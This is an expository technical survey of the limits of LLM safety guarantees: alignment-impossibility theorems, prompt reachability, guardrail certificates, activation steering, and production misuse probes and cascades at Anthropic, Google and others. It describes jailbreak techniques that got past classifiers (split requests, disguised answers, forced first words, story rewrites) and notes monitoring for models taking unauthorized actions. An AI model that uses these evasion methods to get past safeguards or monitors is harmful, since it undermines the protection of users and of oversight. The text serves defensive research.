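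An on-topic answer can also be harmful. The guide model learns which text belongs to a subject, but Emde and colleagues acknowledge that it may not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot could therefore pass the test while recommending a dangerous dose. Because the guide model isn't given the question, it can also accept an answer that suits a different question. For example, "once a year" is a sensible answer to how often to file a tax return, but the test could accept it from a tax chatbot that was asked how often to shower.

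## Bounding what any prompt could do

Bounds for fixed prompts cover only the prompts, or kinds of prompt, that someone tested. VALID's bound covers every prompt, but only because the system checks each response against a second model. For a language model on its own, a well-known theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can always bring out the bad behavior.

### A model as a mixture of two components

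Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one. The probability of a text $s$ is

$$P(s) = \alpha P_-(s) + (1-\alpha) P_+(s),$$

where $P_-$ is the ill-behaved component and $\alpha$ is its weight before any prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The model's behavior after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence.

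A prompt changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after prompt $s$ are

$$\frac{\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_s} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

For example, a string of insults is much more probable under an abusive component than under a polite one, so it raises the odds that the next sentence is abusive too.

The theorem has two conditions. First, the ill-behaved component must keep an average score of at most $\gamma$, a negative number, after every possible prompt. Second, the two components must stay distinguishable. If sentences $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ come from $P_-$, then for every $n$

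$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P_-(s_{n+1}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)}{P_+(s_{n+1}\mid s_1,\ldots,s_n)}\right] > \beta.$$

Each new sentence must therefore raise the log odds of the ill-behaved component by more than $\beta$ on average, however long the text already is.

Under these conditions, for any small $\varepsilon$ there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. A prompt with this many sentences is enough:

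$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

The proof has four steps:

1. Draw $n$ sentences from $P_-$. The log of $P_-(s)/P_+(s)$ is a sum with one term per sentence, and each term averages more than $\beta$, so the sum averages more than $\beta n$.
2. At least one sequence must reach the average. Some actual text $s$ therefore has a log ratio above $\beta n$, and this text is the prompt.
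3. After that prompt, the model's average score differs from the ill-behaved component's by at most $2\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\frac{P_+(s)}{P_-(s)}$, which is less than $\frac{2}{\alpha}e^{-\beta n}$.
4. With $n$ as in the formula, $e^{-\beta n}$ equals $\alpha\varepsilon/4$, so the difference is below $\varepsilon$. The ill-behaved component scores at most $\gamma$, so the whole model scores below $\gamma + \varepsilon$.

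### A starting weight of one in a million

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The three logarithms are 13.8, 2.3 and 1.4, which add up to 17.5. The length then depends only on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Sentences that are enough |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 176 |
| 0.01 | 1,751 |

If every sentence adds exactly 5 to the log odds of the ill-behaved component, it multiplies the odds by 148. The component's weight goes from 0.0001% to 0.015% after one sentence, 2.2% after two, 77% after three and 99.8% after four. With a starting weight of one in a trillion, reaching 99.8% takes seven sentences instead of four. Training that makes bad behavior much rarer may therefore only slightly increase the length of the prompt needed to bring it back.

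The same framework covers some common defenses. If the system samples 100 responses and returns the best-behaved one, the formula gains a term of $\log 100$, which adds less than one sentence to the prompt an attacker needs when $\beta$ is 5. A protective system prompt has a larger effect, because the required length grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have a similar effect. The results for system prompts and conversations need further assumptions about how much the components can differ.

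### Do real models meet the conditions?

The theorem requires the model to have a component that stays ill-behaved sentence after sentence. Wolf and colleagues summarize it more loosely, as applying to any behavior that the model has a finite probability of showing. A model that writes a harmful sentence one time in a million, whatever came before it, fits that summary but has no such component. The theorem doesn't apply to it, and no prompt can make the harmful sentence more likely. The softmax gives every response some probability, so a non-zero probability of harm is nearly automatic, but this doesn't guarantee a persistent harmful component.

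The distinguishability condition can fail too. Suppose the first sentence adds 5 to the log odds and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total never exceeds 10, so a component that starts at one in a million never gets above 2.2%. Wolf and colleagues show that the evidence per sentence may shrink as long as it shrinks slowly enough for the total to keep growing. If $\beta$ is 1 and the $n$th sentence adds $1/\sqrt{n}$, the prompt needs about 90 sentences instead of 18. (The belief-dynamics model of in-context examples has the same shape.)

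Their experiments used Llama 2 13B Chat and two behaviors from a set of written statements, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Nobody can extract the components of a real model, so they fine-tuned copies of the chat model on statements that showed bad behavior, as stand-ins for $P_-$. The estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 5 to 20, and those of $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 18 to 30. With these values, a prompt of a few sentences would be enough. When the researchers gave the chat model prompts written by a stand-in, its responses got worse after about that many sentences, and a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

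These results show that such prompts can work, but they are weak evidence that the chat model is a mixture. The estimate of $\alpha$ comes from the divergence between the chat model and the stand-in. Any two models diverge somewhat, so the method would give a value even if the chat model contained no such component. The chat model also had a different role in each of two experiments. In one it was the well-behaved component, because prompts from the stand-in kept failing. In the other it was the whole mixture, and prompts worked when they came from a second stand-in, trained on statements with a different separator between them. If the first stand-in had been a component with appreciable weight, its prompts should also have worked once they were long enough.

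### Prompts of practical length

The theorem gives no values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for harmful requests to a deployed model. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the prompt in the example might not fit in the model's context window, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing. The guarantee also covers only the first sentence of the response, so it doesn't establish that the model would go on to give a complete set of dangerous instructions.

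The formula also doesn't show that short prompts are safe. A prompt of length $n$ is sufficient, but much shorter prompts may also work. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard, but justifying a limit would require a proof that no prompt below it succeeds.

### The outputs a prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) use control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system, to try to prove limits on what any prompt can make a model do. They start from a fixed text, to which an attacker or user can add at most $k$ tokens. The reachable set contains every output that some choice of those tokens makes the model produce at temperature 0. If an output is outside the set, no choice of those tokens can produce it.

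They prove a bound for a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention step. At each position, the head computes a weighted average of vectors, one per token. Let $g$ be the total weight of the original tokens before normalization, $w$ the largest weight that one added token can receive, and $C$ the greatest length of an added token's vector. The added tokens' contribution to the output has a length of at most

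$$\frac{kw}{g + kw}\,C.$$

Now take a target output and let $y_\perp$ be the part of the head's original output that is at right angles to it. To reach the target, the added tokens have to cancel this part. They also dilute it, by a factor of $g/(g + kw)$ at most. The denominators cancel, so the target is unreachable if

$$\lVert y_\perp \rVert > k\,\frac{wC}{g}.$$

For example, let $g = 10$, $w = 2$ and $C = 1$, and let $y_\perp$ have length 0.9. The right side is then $0.2k$, where $k$ is the number of added tokens. With four tokens it is 0.8, which is less than 0.9, so no four-token prompt can reach the target. With five it is 1.0, so the theorem no longer rules out reaching the target.

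The threshold grows in proportion to the number of added tokens, but their share of the output levels off. In the example, that share is at most 50% with 5 added tokens, 90% with 45 and 99% with 495. A long prompt can almost completely outweigh the original text, so the bound excludes fewer outputs as prompts get longer. The bound is also one-sided, since an output it does not exclude may still be unreachable.

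For a real head, the bound can be very loose because the largest possible weight $w$ grows exponentially with the sizes of the head's matrices and input vectors. If the exponent is 10, $w$ is about 22,000, and a single token would be enough to lift the exclusion in the example.

### From one head to a full model

The proof holds the original tokens' vectors fixed while the prompt varies. That is reasonable in the first layer, where the vectors are embeddings, but by the second layer the prompt has already changed them, so $g$ and $y_\perp$ also depend on the prompt. A full model also adds up the outputs of many heads, passes them through nonlinear feed-forward steps and repeats this dozens of times. Bounds on each layer could in principle be combined, but their slack would multiply. If each of 32 layers could at most double a difference, the bound for the whole model would allow it to grow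 by a factor of about 4 billion.

The theorem also excludes only one exact output vector. Proving that a prompt can't produce the token "Sure" would mean excluding a large region, containing every final state that makes "Sure" the most probable token. Bhargava and colleagues leave the analysis of several layers with nonlinear steps as an open problem. A 2026 survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, *When control meets large language models*, found that work combining control theory and language models still had no common framework.

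### Experiments on unlikely next tokens

The experiments in *What's the Magic Word?* give a lower bound on the reachable set by finding prompts that produce chosen outputs. For each excerpt of Wikipedia text, the researchers chose a target token and ran an automated search for up to 10 tokens that, placed before the excerpt, would make the target the most probable next token. The table shows how often the search succeeded.

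| Target token | Falcon 7B | Llama 7B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next token in the text | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the 75 most probable tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Drawn evenly from most to least probable | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Adding four tokens or fewer made some of the least probable tokens the most probable. When the search succeeded, the number of tokens it needed depended little on how improbable the target had been. So a very low probability under an ordinary prompt, such as the tiny risks Angell and colleagues estimated, is poor evidence that no short prompt could make the same output likely.

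The success rates are lower limits, because a failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable. They were also measured only for single tokens, from early models continuing encyclopedia text. Control over the first token matters more in a chat model, where the opening words largely determine whether it refuses. But safety training may make the tokens that begin a compliant answer harder to reach, and a harmful response needs many suitable tokens in a row.

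### Certificates for a guardrail classifier

Proofs are much easier when they cover only the last step of a small classifier. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) took this approach with guardrail classifiers, separate models that score text for harm. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and studied only toxic text.

Each classifier turns a text into a final hidden state $x$ of $d$ numbers, then scores it by logistic regression, $f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w$ now stands for the weights of this last step. The researchers recorded the states of 10,000 known harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for the $i$-th number. The box is convex, so it contains every point on the line between any two of its points. If every point in the box scores above the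 detection threshold, the classifier has a certificate for that region.

Checking one point is enough. The function $\sigma$ always rises with its input, so the lowest score is where $w \cdot x + b$ is smallest. That sum has a separate term for each number, so each can be minimized on its own, by taking the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative:

$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i l_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i u_i.$$

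If the score at this worst point is above the threshold, so is the score at every other point in the box. Checking this takes a few thousand multiplications for a state of 4,096 numbers, even though the box has $2^{4096}$ corners.

Suppose $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and the threshold is 0.5. Two harmful texts have the states (1, 0) and (3, 4), and both score 0.88, so the classifier catches them. The box that runs from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 4 has its lowest score, 0.12, at (1, 4), so the certificate fails even though there may be no texts in that corner. Kezins and colleagues rotate the axes to fit the box more tightly and also try several smaller boxes, but both versions can still contain empty space.

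### What the certificates found

Every box failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds the researchers tried. Even without the method, the single boxes were certain to fail, because a single box contains all the harmful texts used to draw it, and some of those texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds.

A pass would have been more informative, but the boxes represented harmful text poorly. For Llama, the single box contained only 23% of new harmful texts from the same dataset. For GPT-2, it contained 83% of the harmful texts and about 65% of the harmless ones, a figure calculated from the published precision. A classifier would have had to flag most harmless text for that box to be certified.

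The second method replaces the box with a mixture of Gaussian distributions fitted to the harmful states. If the states follow a Gaussian distribution, so does $z = w \cdot x + b$, and a standard formula gives the share of states with $z$ above the threshold. For example, if $z$ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the threshold is 0, the share is 91%. The table compares these estimates with the share of 100 harmful test texts that each classifier flagged.

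| Classifier | Test texts flagged | Gaussian estimate | Gaussian estimate at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 80% | 80% (same threshold) |

The estimates for BERT and Llama are 31 and 20 points below the direct counts. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same test texts, which makes the counts somewhat optimistic, but probably not enough to explain these gaps. More likely, the Gaussians fit the states badly. For Llama, the researchers had too little data to estimate correlations between the numbers in a state, so they had to ignore them. The estimates also leave out how often the lower thresholds flag harmless texts. At those thresholds, BERT flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts and GPT-2 flagged 83.

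Even a successful certificate would bound only the detector's score, and only inside the box. A new kind of harmful prompt could produce a state outside the box, where the certificate guarantees nothing. The certificate also doesn't cover the behavior of the language model behind the detector, which might refuse a prompt that the detector misses. And because the method starts from the final hidden state, it doesn't show which points in the box any real text produces. Kezins and colleagues could not turn their worst points back into prompts.

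### Steered states that no prompt produces

Steering experiments also study states that may not correspond to any text. Adding or ablating a direction in a chat model's activations can make it answer harmful requests, but this doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt produces the steered states.

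A model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, so its unedited states at a given layer and position form a finite set of points. Because the space around these points is continuous, a shift from one of them in an arbitrary direction has no chance of landing exactly on another.

A steering vector is not arbitrary, however, because researchers compute it from the model's own states. To cover this case, the proof looks at the squared distance between a steered state and the state from some other prompt,

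$$D(\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(x') - (h_\theta(x) + v_\theta) \rVert^2,$$

as a function of the model's weights $\theta$. Here $v_\theta$ is a difference-of-means vector from the same model. The function is real-analytic, roughly meaning that it is smooth enough to equal its Taylor series near every point. A function like this is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is above zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights then almost surely give no match, and an earlier result about training extends this to models after any finite number of gradient steps.

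Someone could still choose a vector that forces a match at one token. Another theorem shows that the states would almost surely differ again at the next token.

### Assumptions behind the proof

One assumption is that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set used to compute the vector. Mishra and colleagues say this is true of all practical sets, but chat templates violate it, since every formatted prompt begins and ends with the same markers. The problem looks fixable, because if both sets end in the same token, its contribution cancels in the difference of means.

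Exact arithmetic is a more serious assumption. A state of 4,096 numbers stored in 16 bits each has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts of about 3,900 tokens outnumber those values, so some must share a state at any one position and layer. The argument from probability zero therefore no longer rules out a prompt reaching a steered state, though this doesn't show that one can. The researchers repeated their tests on a model with 4-bit weights and saw the same pattern, but they leave the theory of rounded states to future work.

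The theorem's largest limitation is that it covers only exact matches. It does not rule out a prompt whose state differs from the steered state by one part in a billion, which would produce practically the same response. Exact matching is also too strict a test of whether two prompts do the same thing. The proof builds on a result that different prompts almost surely never share a state, and this applies even to two harmful requests that the model refuses in the same words. The proof therefore does not support the paper's stronger claim that no real prompt produces the steered behavior.

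### Searching for a matching prompt

Experiments by Mishra and colleagues give some evidence about near matches. They steered three models, each with at most about a billion parameters, either away from refusal or toward an "evil" persona. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every vocabulary token at each position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token of steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as usual.

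The failure at the first token was close to guaranteed, because steering changed the state at every position and, without steering, the state at the first position can take only one value per vocabulary entry. This failure is therefore weak evidence about the last prompt token, where the state depends on the whole prompt.

In a second, more relevant test, the researchers placed up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, this often worked as a jailbreak. But as examples were added, the model's hidden states moved further from the steered ones. A prompt can therefore produce a similar response through different hidden states. This is also compatible with the belief-dynamics model, which doesn't require the hidden states to match.

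### From steering results to prompt risk

Mishra and colleagues also compared steering with an attack that forces the first word of the response. The table shows the share of 572 harmful requests that each model did not refuse, as judged by searching the responses for refusal phrases.

| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |
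| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |

Latent adversarial training exposes a model to harmful changes in its hidden states and trains it to behave well despite them. The forced-word attack never worked on the model trained this way, but steering still did, so the steering result would have greatly overstated the model's vulnerability to the forced-word attack. That was only one simple attack, though, and a better one might have succeeded. On the other two models, steering and the forced word gave similar results.

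For models with public weights, the steering result is itself a measure of risk, because anyone can edit the hidden states. For a model that outsiders reach only through text, it shows that the model can still produce the harmful response and that a certain internal change is enough to release it. Whether a prompt can cause a similar change has to be measured separately. (Angell and colleagues' estimates avoid the problem because they correct for the steering.)

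A practical check is to compare the steering strength with the shifts that real prompts cause. In the earlier two-number example, refused harmful requests had an average projection of 3.54, and rewording one lowered its projection to 2.47. If steering makes the model comply at a projection of 2.5, a real prompt has already reached that level. If the model complies only at −10, far outside the range of the tested prompts, the experiment is weak evidence of a risk from prompts.

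## Choosing a threshold and monitoring a deployed model

The best threshold for a detector on a deployed model depends heavily on how rare harmful prompts are.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, so a million prompts include 100 harmful ones. The table shows how a detector with 95% recall would perform at three false-positive rates.

| False-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
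|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

The table holds recall fixed, but with a real detector a stricter threshold also catches fewer harmful prompts. How much recall to give up depends on the costs. If missing a harmful prompt is as bad as $c$ false alarms, the operator should flag a prompt when its probability $p$ of being harmful satisfies

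$$p > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 999$, that means flagging anything above 0.1%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the prompts the detector scores at 10% should be harmful. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts greatly overestimates the chance of harm on ordinary traffic, where 1 in 10,000 prompts is harmful. If the probe gives a prompt a 99% chance of being harmful, the odds are 99 to 1. Multiplying them by the true starting odds of 1 to 9,999 gives 99 to 9,999, or a chance of about 1%.

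This correction assumes that prompts in deployment resemble the training prompts, an assumption that often failed in the tests on held-out datasets. A simpler method is to score a sample of harmless traffic and set the threshold so that, say, 0.1% of it scores higher. The sample has to be large, because with 10,000 harmless prompts only ten score above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.2%.

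The false-positive rate also depends on whether each message or each conversation counts as one case. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of messages would interrupt 9.5% of harmless 100-message conversations if its errors were independent.

### A second check on flagged prompts

A cascade reduces false alarms by sending prompts flagged by a fast probe to a slower, more accurate classifier. Suppose 100 out of a million prompts are harmful, and the probe flags 99% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. The second classifier then runs on about 50,000 prompts, a twentieth of the traffic. If it confirms 96% of the harmful prompts it receives and 0.2% of the harmless ones, the cascade catches about 95 harmful prompts and raises about 100 false alarms.

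The second classifier has to make different mistakes from the probe. If their mistakes overlap enough that the classifier confirms 2% of the harmless prompts the probe flags, the number of final false alarms rises to 1,000 and the share of correct flags falls from 49% to 9%.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built such a cascade for Anthropic, meant to stop jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

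Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Red-teamers got past it by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces, or by making the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then keeps checking the response in the context of the prompt. It needed 50% more compute than the old system. Most of the later work aimed to lower that, and the largest reduction came from a linear probe.

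At each token, the probe joins the hidden states from all layers into one vector $\psi_t$ and computes a logit, $z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b$. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per state, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. The first averages the logits over 16 consecutive tokens to give $\bar z_t$, so that one odd token can't cause a flag. (When the probe is running, an exponential moving average does the same job and needs only one stored number.) The second change deals with labels that describe a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for scoring that passage as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token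 by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ puts more of the weight on the highest logits.

If a harmful exchange has smoothed logits of −4, −4 and 3, and $\tau = 1$, the unweighted average of the losses is 2.7, nearly all of it from the first two tokens. With the weights, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss is only 0.06. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on the token with the highest logit, the one most likely to cause a false alarm.

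Earlier tests at Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. The new probe almost matched a classifier built from a much larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A cascade needs classifiers that make different errors, and the probe's errors overlapped less with the Haiku classifier's than another text classifier's did.

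In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The score for those exchanges is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Cost relative to the previous system | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
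|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system saves a great deal of compute, but its gain in robustness is less certain. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is consistent with a true rate between 0.0001 and 0.028 per thousand queries, a range that includes the rates of the other three systems. The systems also protected different models, and the red-teamers' questions and rewards changed during testing.

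In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, red-teamers found no jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Red-teamers found no such jailbreak for the cascade of text classifiers either, but experts outside the bounty program later broke that system with automated tools and a lot of effort.

Cunningham and colleagues report a final refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the original 2025 system. The rate was already below 0.38% before they added the probe, according to their table. They measured the 0.05% rate in a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on the scores. That rate includes correct flags. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught 95% of those, 95 of its 500 flags per million exchanges would be correct, or 19%.

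### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes mostly on short prompts because training on long ones took 22 times the resources. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made by surrounding a request with large amounts of code.

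Probes that average over the whole prompt failed this test because only a small share of the prompt was harmful. Attention probes, which learn to give some tokens more weight, have the same problem. If a harmful token gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it makes up 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.3% in a million-token prompt.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution. A design called MultiMax does so for several learned scores and adds up the results. But a million tokens also give a harmless prompt a million chances to get a high score, the problem that Doda's maximum over tokens had. The design the researchers selected is a compromise. It computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest:

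$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is a token's score and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. (The actual probe has ten sets of scores and weights.)

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention over all tokens | 87.9% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
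| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The selected design performs nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts, without the extra training. An automated search that wrote and tested about 2,500 designs found one that did about equally well and also relied on maximums.

The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. To compare accuracy, Kramár and colleagues took a weighted average of the error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. Because the weights apply to rates, the trade-off between individual errors depends on how common attacks are. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, missing an attack counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

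The selected probe had a published error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. These figures fit a weight of 2 for missed attacks, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the error would be 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for Flash. The probe is therefore somewhat less accurate than Flash, but it costs much less to run.

A cascade combining the probe and Flash did better than either alone. The probe classified the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. However, the error bars are wide, and the researchers compared settings on the test data. Attacks written to evade detection remained a serious weakness. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

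### A probe for cyber misuse by agents

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, a detector that has to find the harmful part of a long session in which a model uses tools. The probe works on Beam, a model from Reflection AI. At each token, the probe compresses the hidden state from one layer to 64 numbers and uses them to update a running memory of 128 numbers, so the score can depend on earlier parts of the session.

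The labels are more detailed than in the other two systems. A language model divides each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A judge works through a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. When an answer is uncertain, the judge follows both possibilities and labels the chunk only if every path leads to the same verdict. This process produced about a million labeled chunks for training. In matched tests, probes trained on these labels were much better at locating harm than probes trained on one label per session, but slightly worse at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones.

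The researchers set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. On test sessions, the results were as follows.

| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 as a text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is much better than Kimi K3 at finding the harmful chunks, but at this setting the two are nearly equal at deciding whether a session contains any harm. The comparison favors the probe because it learned from the same judge that labeled the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. Leaving out the chunks the judge was unsure about probably made the test easier for both.

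A 5% false-positive rate would be too high to use on ordinary traffic, but it was measured on harmless sessions that were deliberately difficult. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, and at a stricter threshold it flagged 0.09%. If one session in 10,000 were harmful and the probe caught the same share of them as in the test data, about 1.7% of flagged sessions would be harmful at the first threshold and 8% at the stricter one. The stricter threshold also catches fewer harmful sessions (80% instead of 94%) and fewer harmful chunks (65% instead of 93%).

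Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks by an automated red-teaming agent. The success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% when they counted only attacks that the probe failed to flag by the end of the response. However, at least one attack still got through for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors tested, and the attacker could not adapt to the probe. On short, isolated requests, text monitors were more accurate than the probe at low false-positive rates.

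With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed the model's output by 4.8% when both ran on the same four GPUs. Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the slowdown to 0.6%, the figure the paper emphasizes, but output per GPU was then about 20% lower than without the probe.

### Why check both the prompt and the response

The Gemini probes read only the prompt, including earlier turns of the conversation, while the Anthropic and Reflection AI systems also read the response as the model writes it. Only a check on the prompt can act before any harmful text exists, and the Reflection AI probe caught most of the replayed attacks before the answer began.

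A prompt check still can't show what the response will be. Some of the split-up requests that got past Anthropic's prompt classifier became recognizable only when the model started to put the pieces together. An agent also receives new text from files and tools after the user's prompt, so a check at the start of the session can't cover everything that influences the agent.

Response checks can come too late. In the Reflection AI test, the probe first flagged 795 of 2,828 harmful sessions after the first harmful chunk, and it never flagged another 168. To stop harmful text from reaching the user, the system has to hold back each token until the probe has scored it. This raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds when the probe shared the model's GPUs.

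Separate thresholds for requests and responses let an operator treat a harmful request as a warning and still deliver a safe reply. The Reflection AI probe does this imperfectly, flagging 21% of the chunks labeled harmless in harmful sessions, compared with 0.8% in harmless sessions. The judge may have mislabeled some of the flagged chunks in harmful sessions, since the researchers read a number of them and found some that were harmful.

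### Which companies use probes

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues say their final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their measurements come from the shadow deployment.

OpenAI uses probes to watch for unauthorized actions by its own models as well as for misuse. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run at every sampled token during internal training and evaluation with tools. They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute. The whole system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Probes need very little compute, so the later stages presumably account for most of that. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists those stages as a model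 that reviews the flagged activity, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that misalignment monitoring covers all customer use of the model with tools, and that this monitoring system is based on the internal one. Activation probes therefore probably run on customer traffic too.

### What to do after a flag

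The right response to a flag depends on how often flags are correct. At the 9% precision in the opening example, suspending every flagged account would punish about ten innocent users for each guilty one. Sending the case to a second classifier has almost no effect on the user. Between these extremes, the operator can stop the response, steer the model toward a safe answer, or switch on a component that makes it refuse, as SafeSwitch does.

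OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a measure that applies to users rather than single responses. When a user is flagged as potentially high risk, GPT-6 Astra can refuse more kinds of requests that have both harmful and legitimate uses. OpenAI's internal system alerts staff to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That rule suits a training run better than a customer's conversation, where a 30-minute delay would be much more disruptive.

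False alarms fall mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short, legitimate security questions. If its errors were independent, a security researcher who asked 50 such questions would have a 97% chance of at least one false flag. An average false-positive rate hides this difference, so operators should measure the rate separately for groups such as security staff and chemistry students, and give these users a way to appeal.

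### Measuring again after an update

Further training can change the hidden states that a probe was fitted to. Latent Guard still worked after fine-tuning, but other probes may not. After each model update, the operator should retrain or at least retest the probe, reset the threshold on fresh harmless traffic, and run the probe in a shadow deployment before acting on its flags.

Operators can also reuse old attacks, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. To test a probe this way, the operator has to run the attacks through the new model, because its hidden states and responses will differ from the recorded ones.

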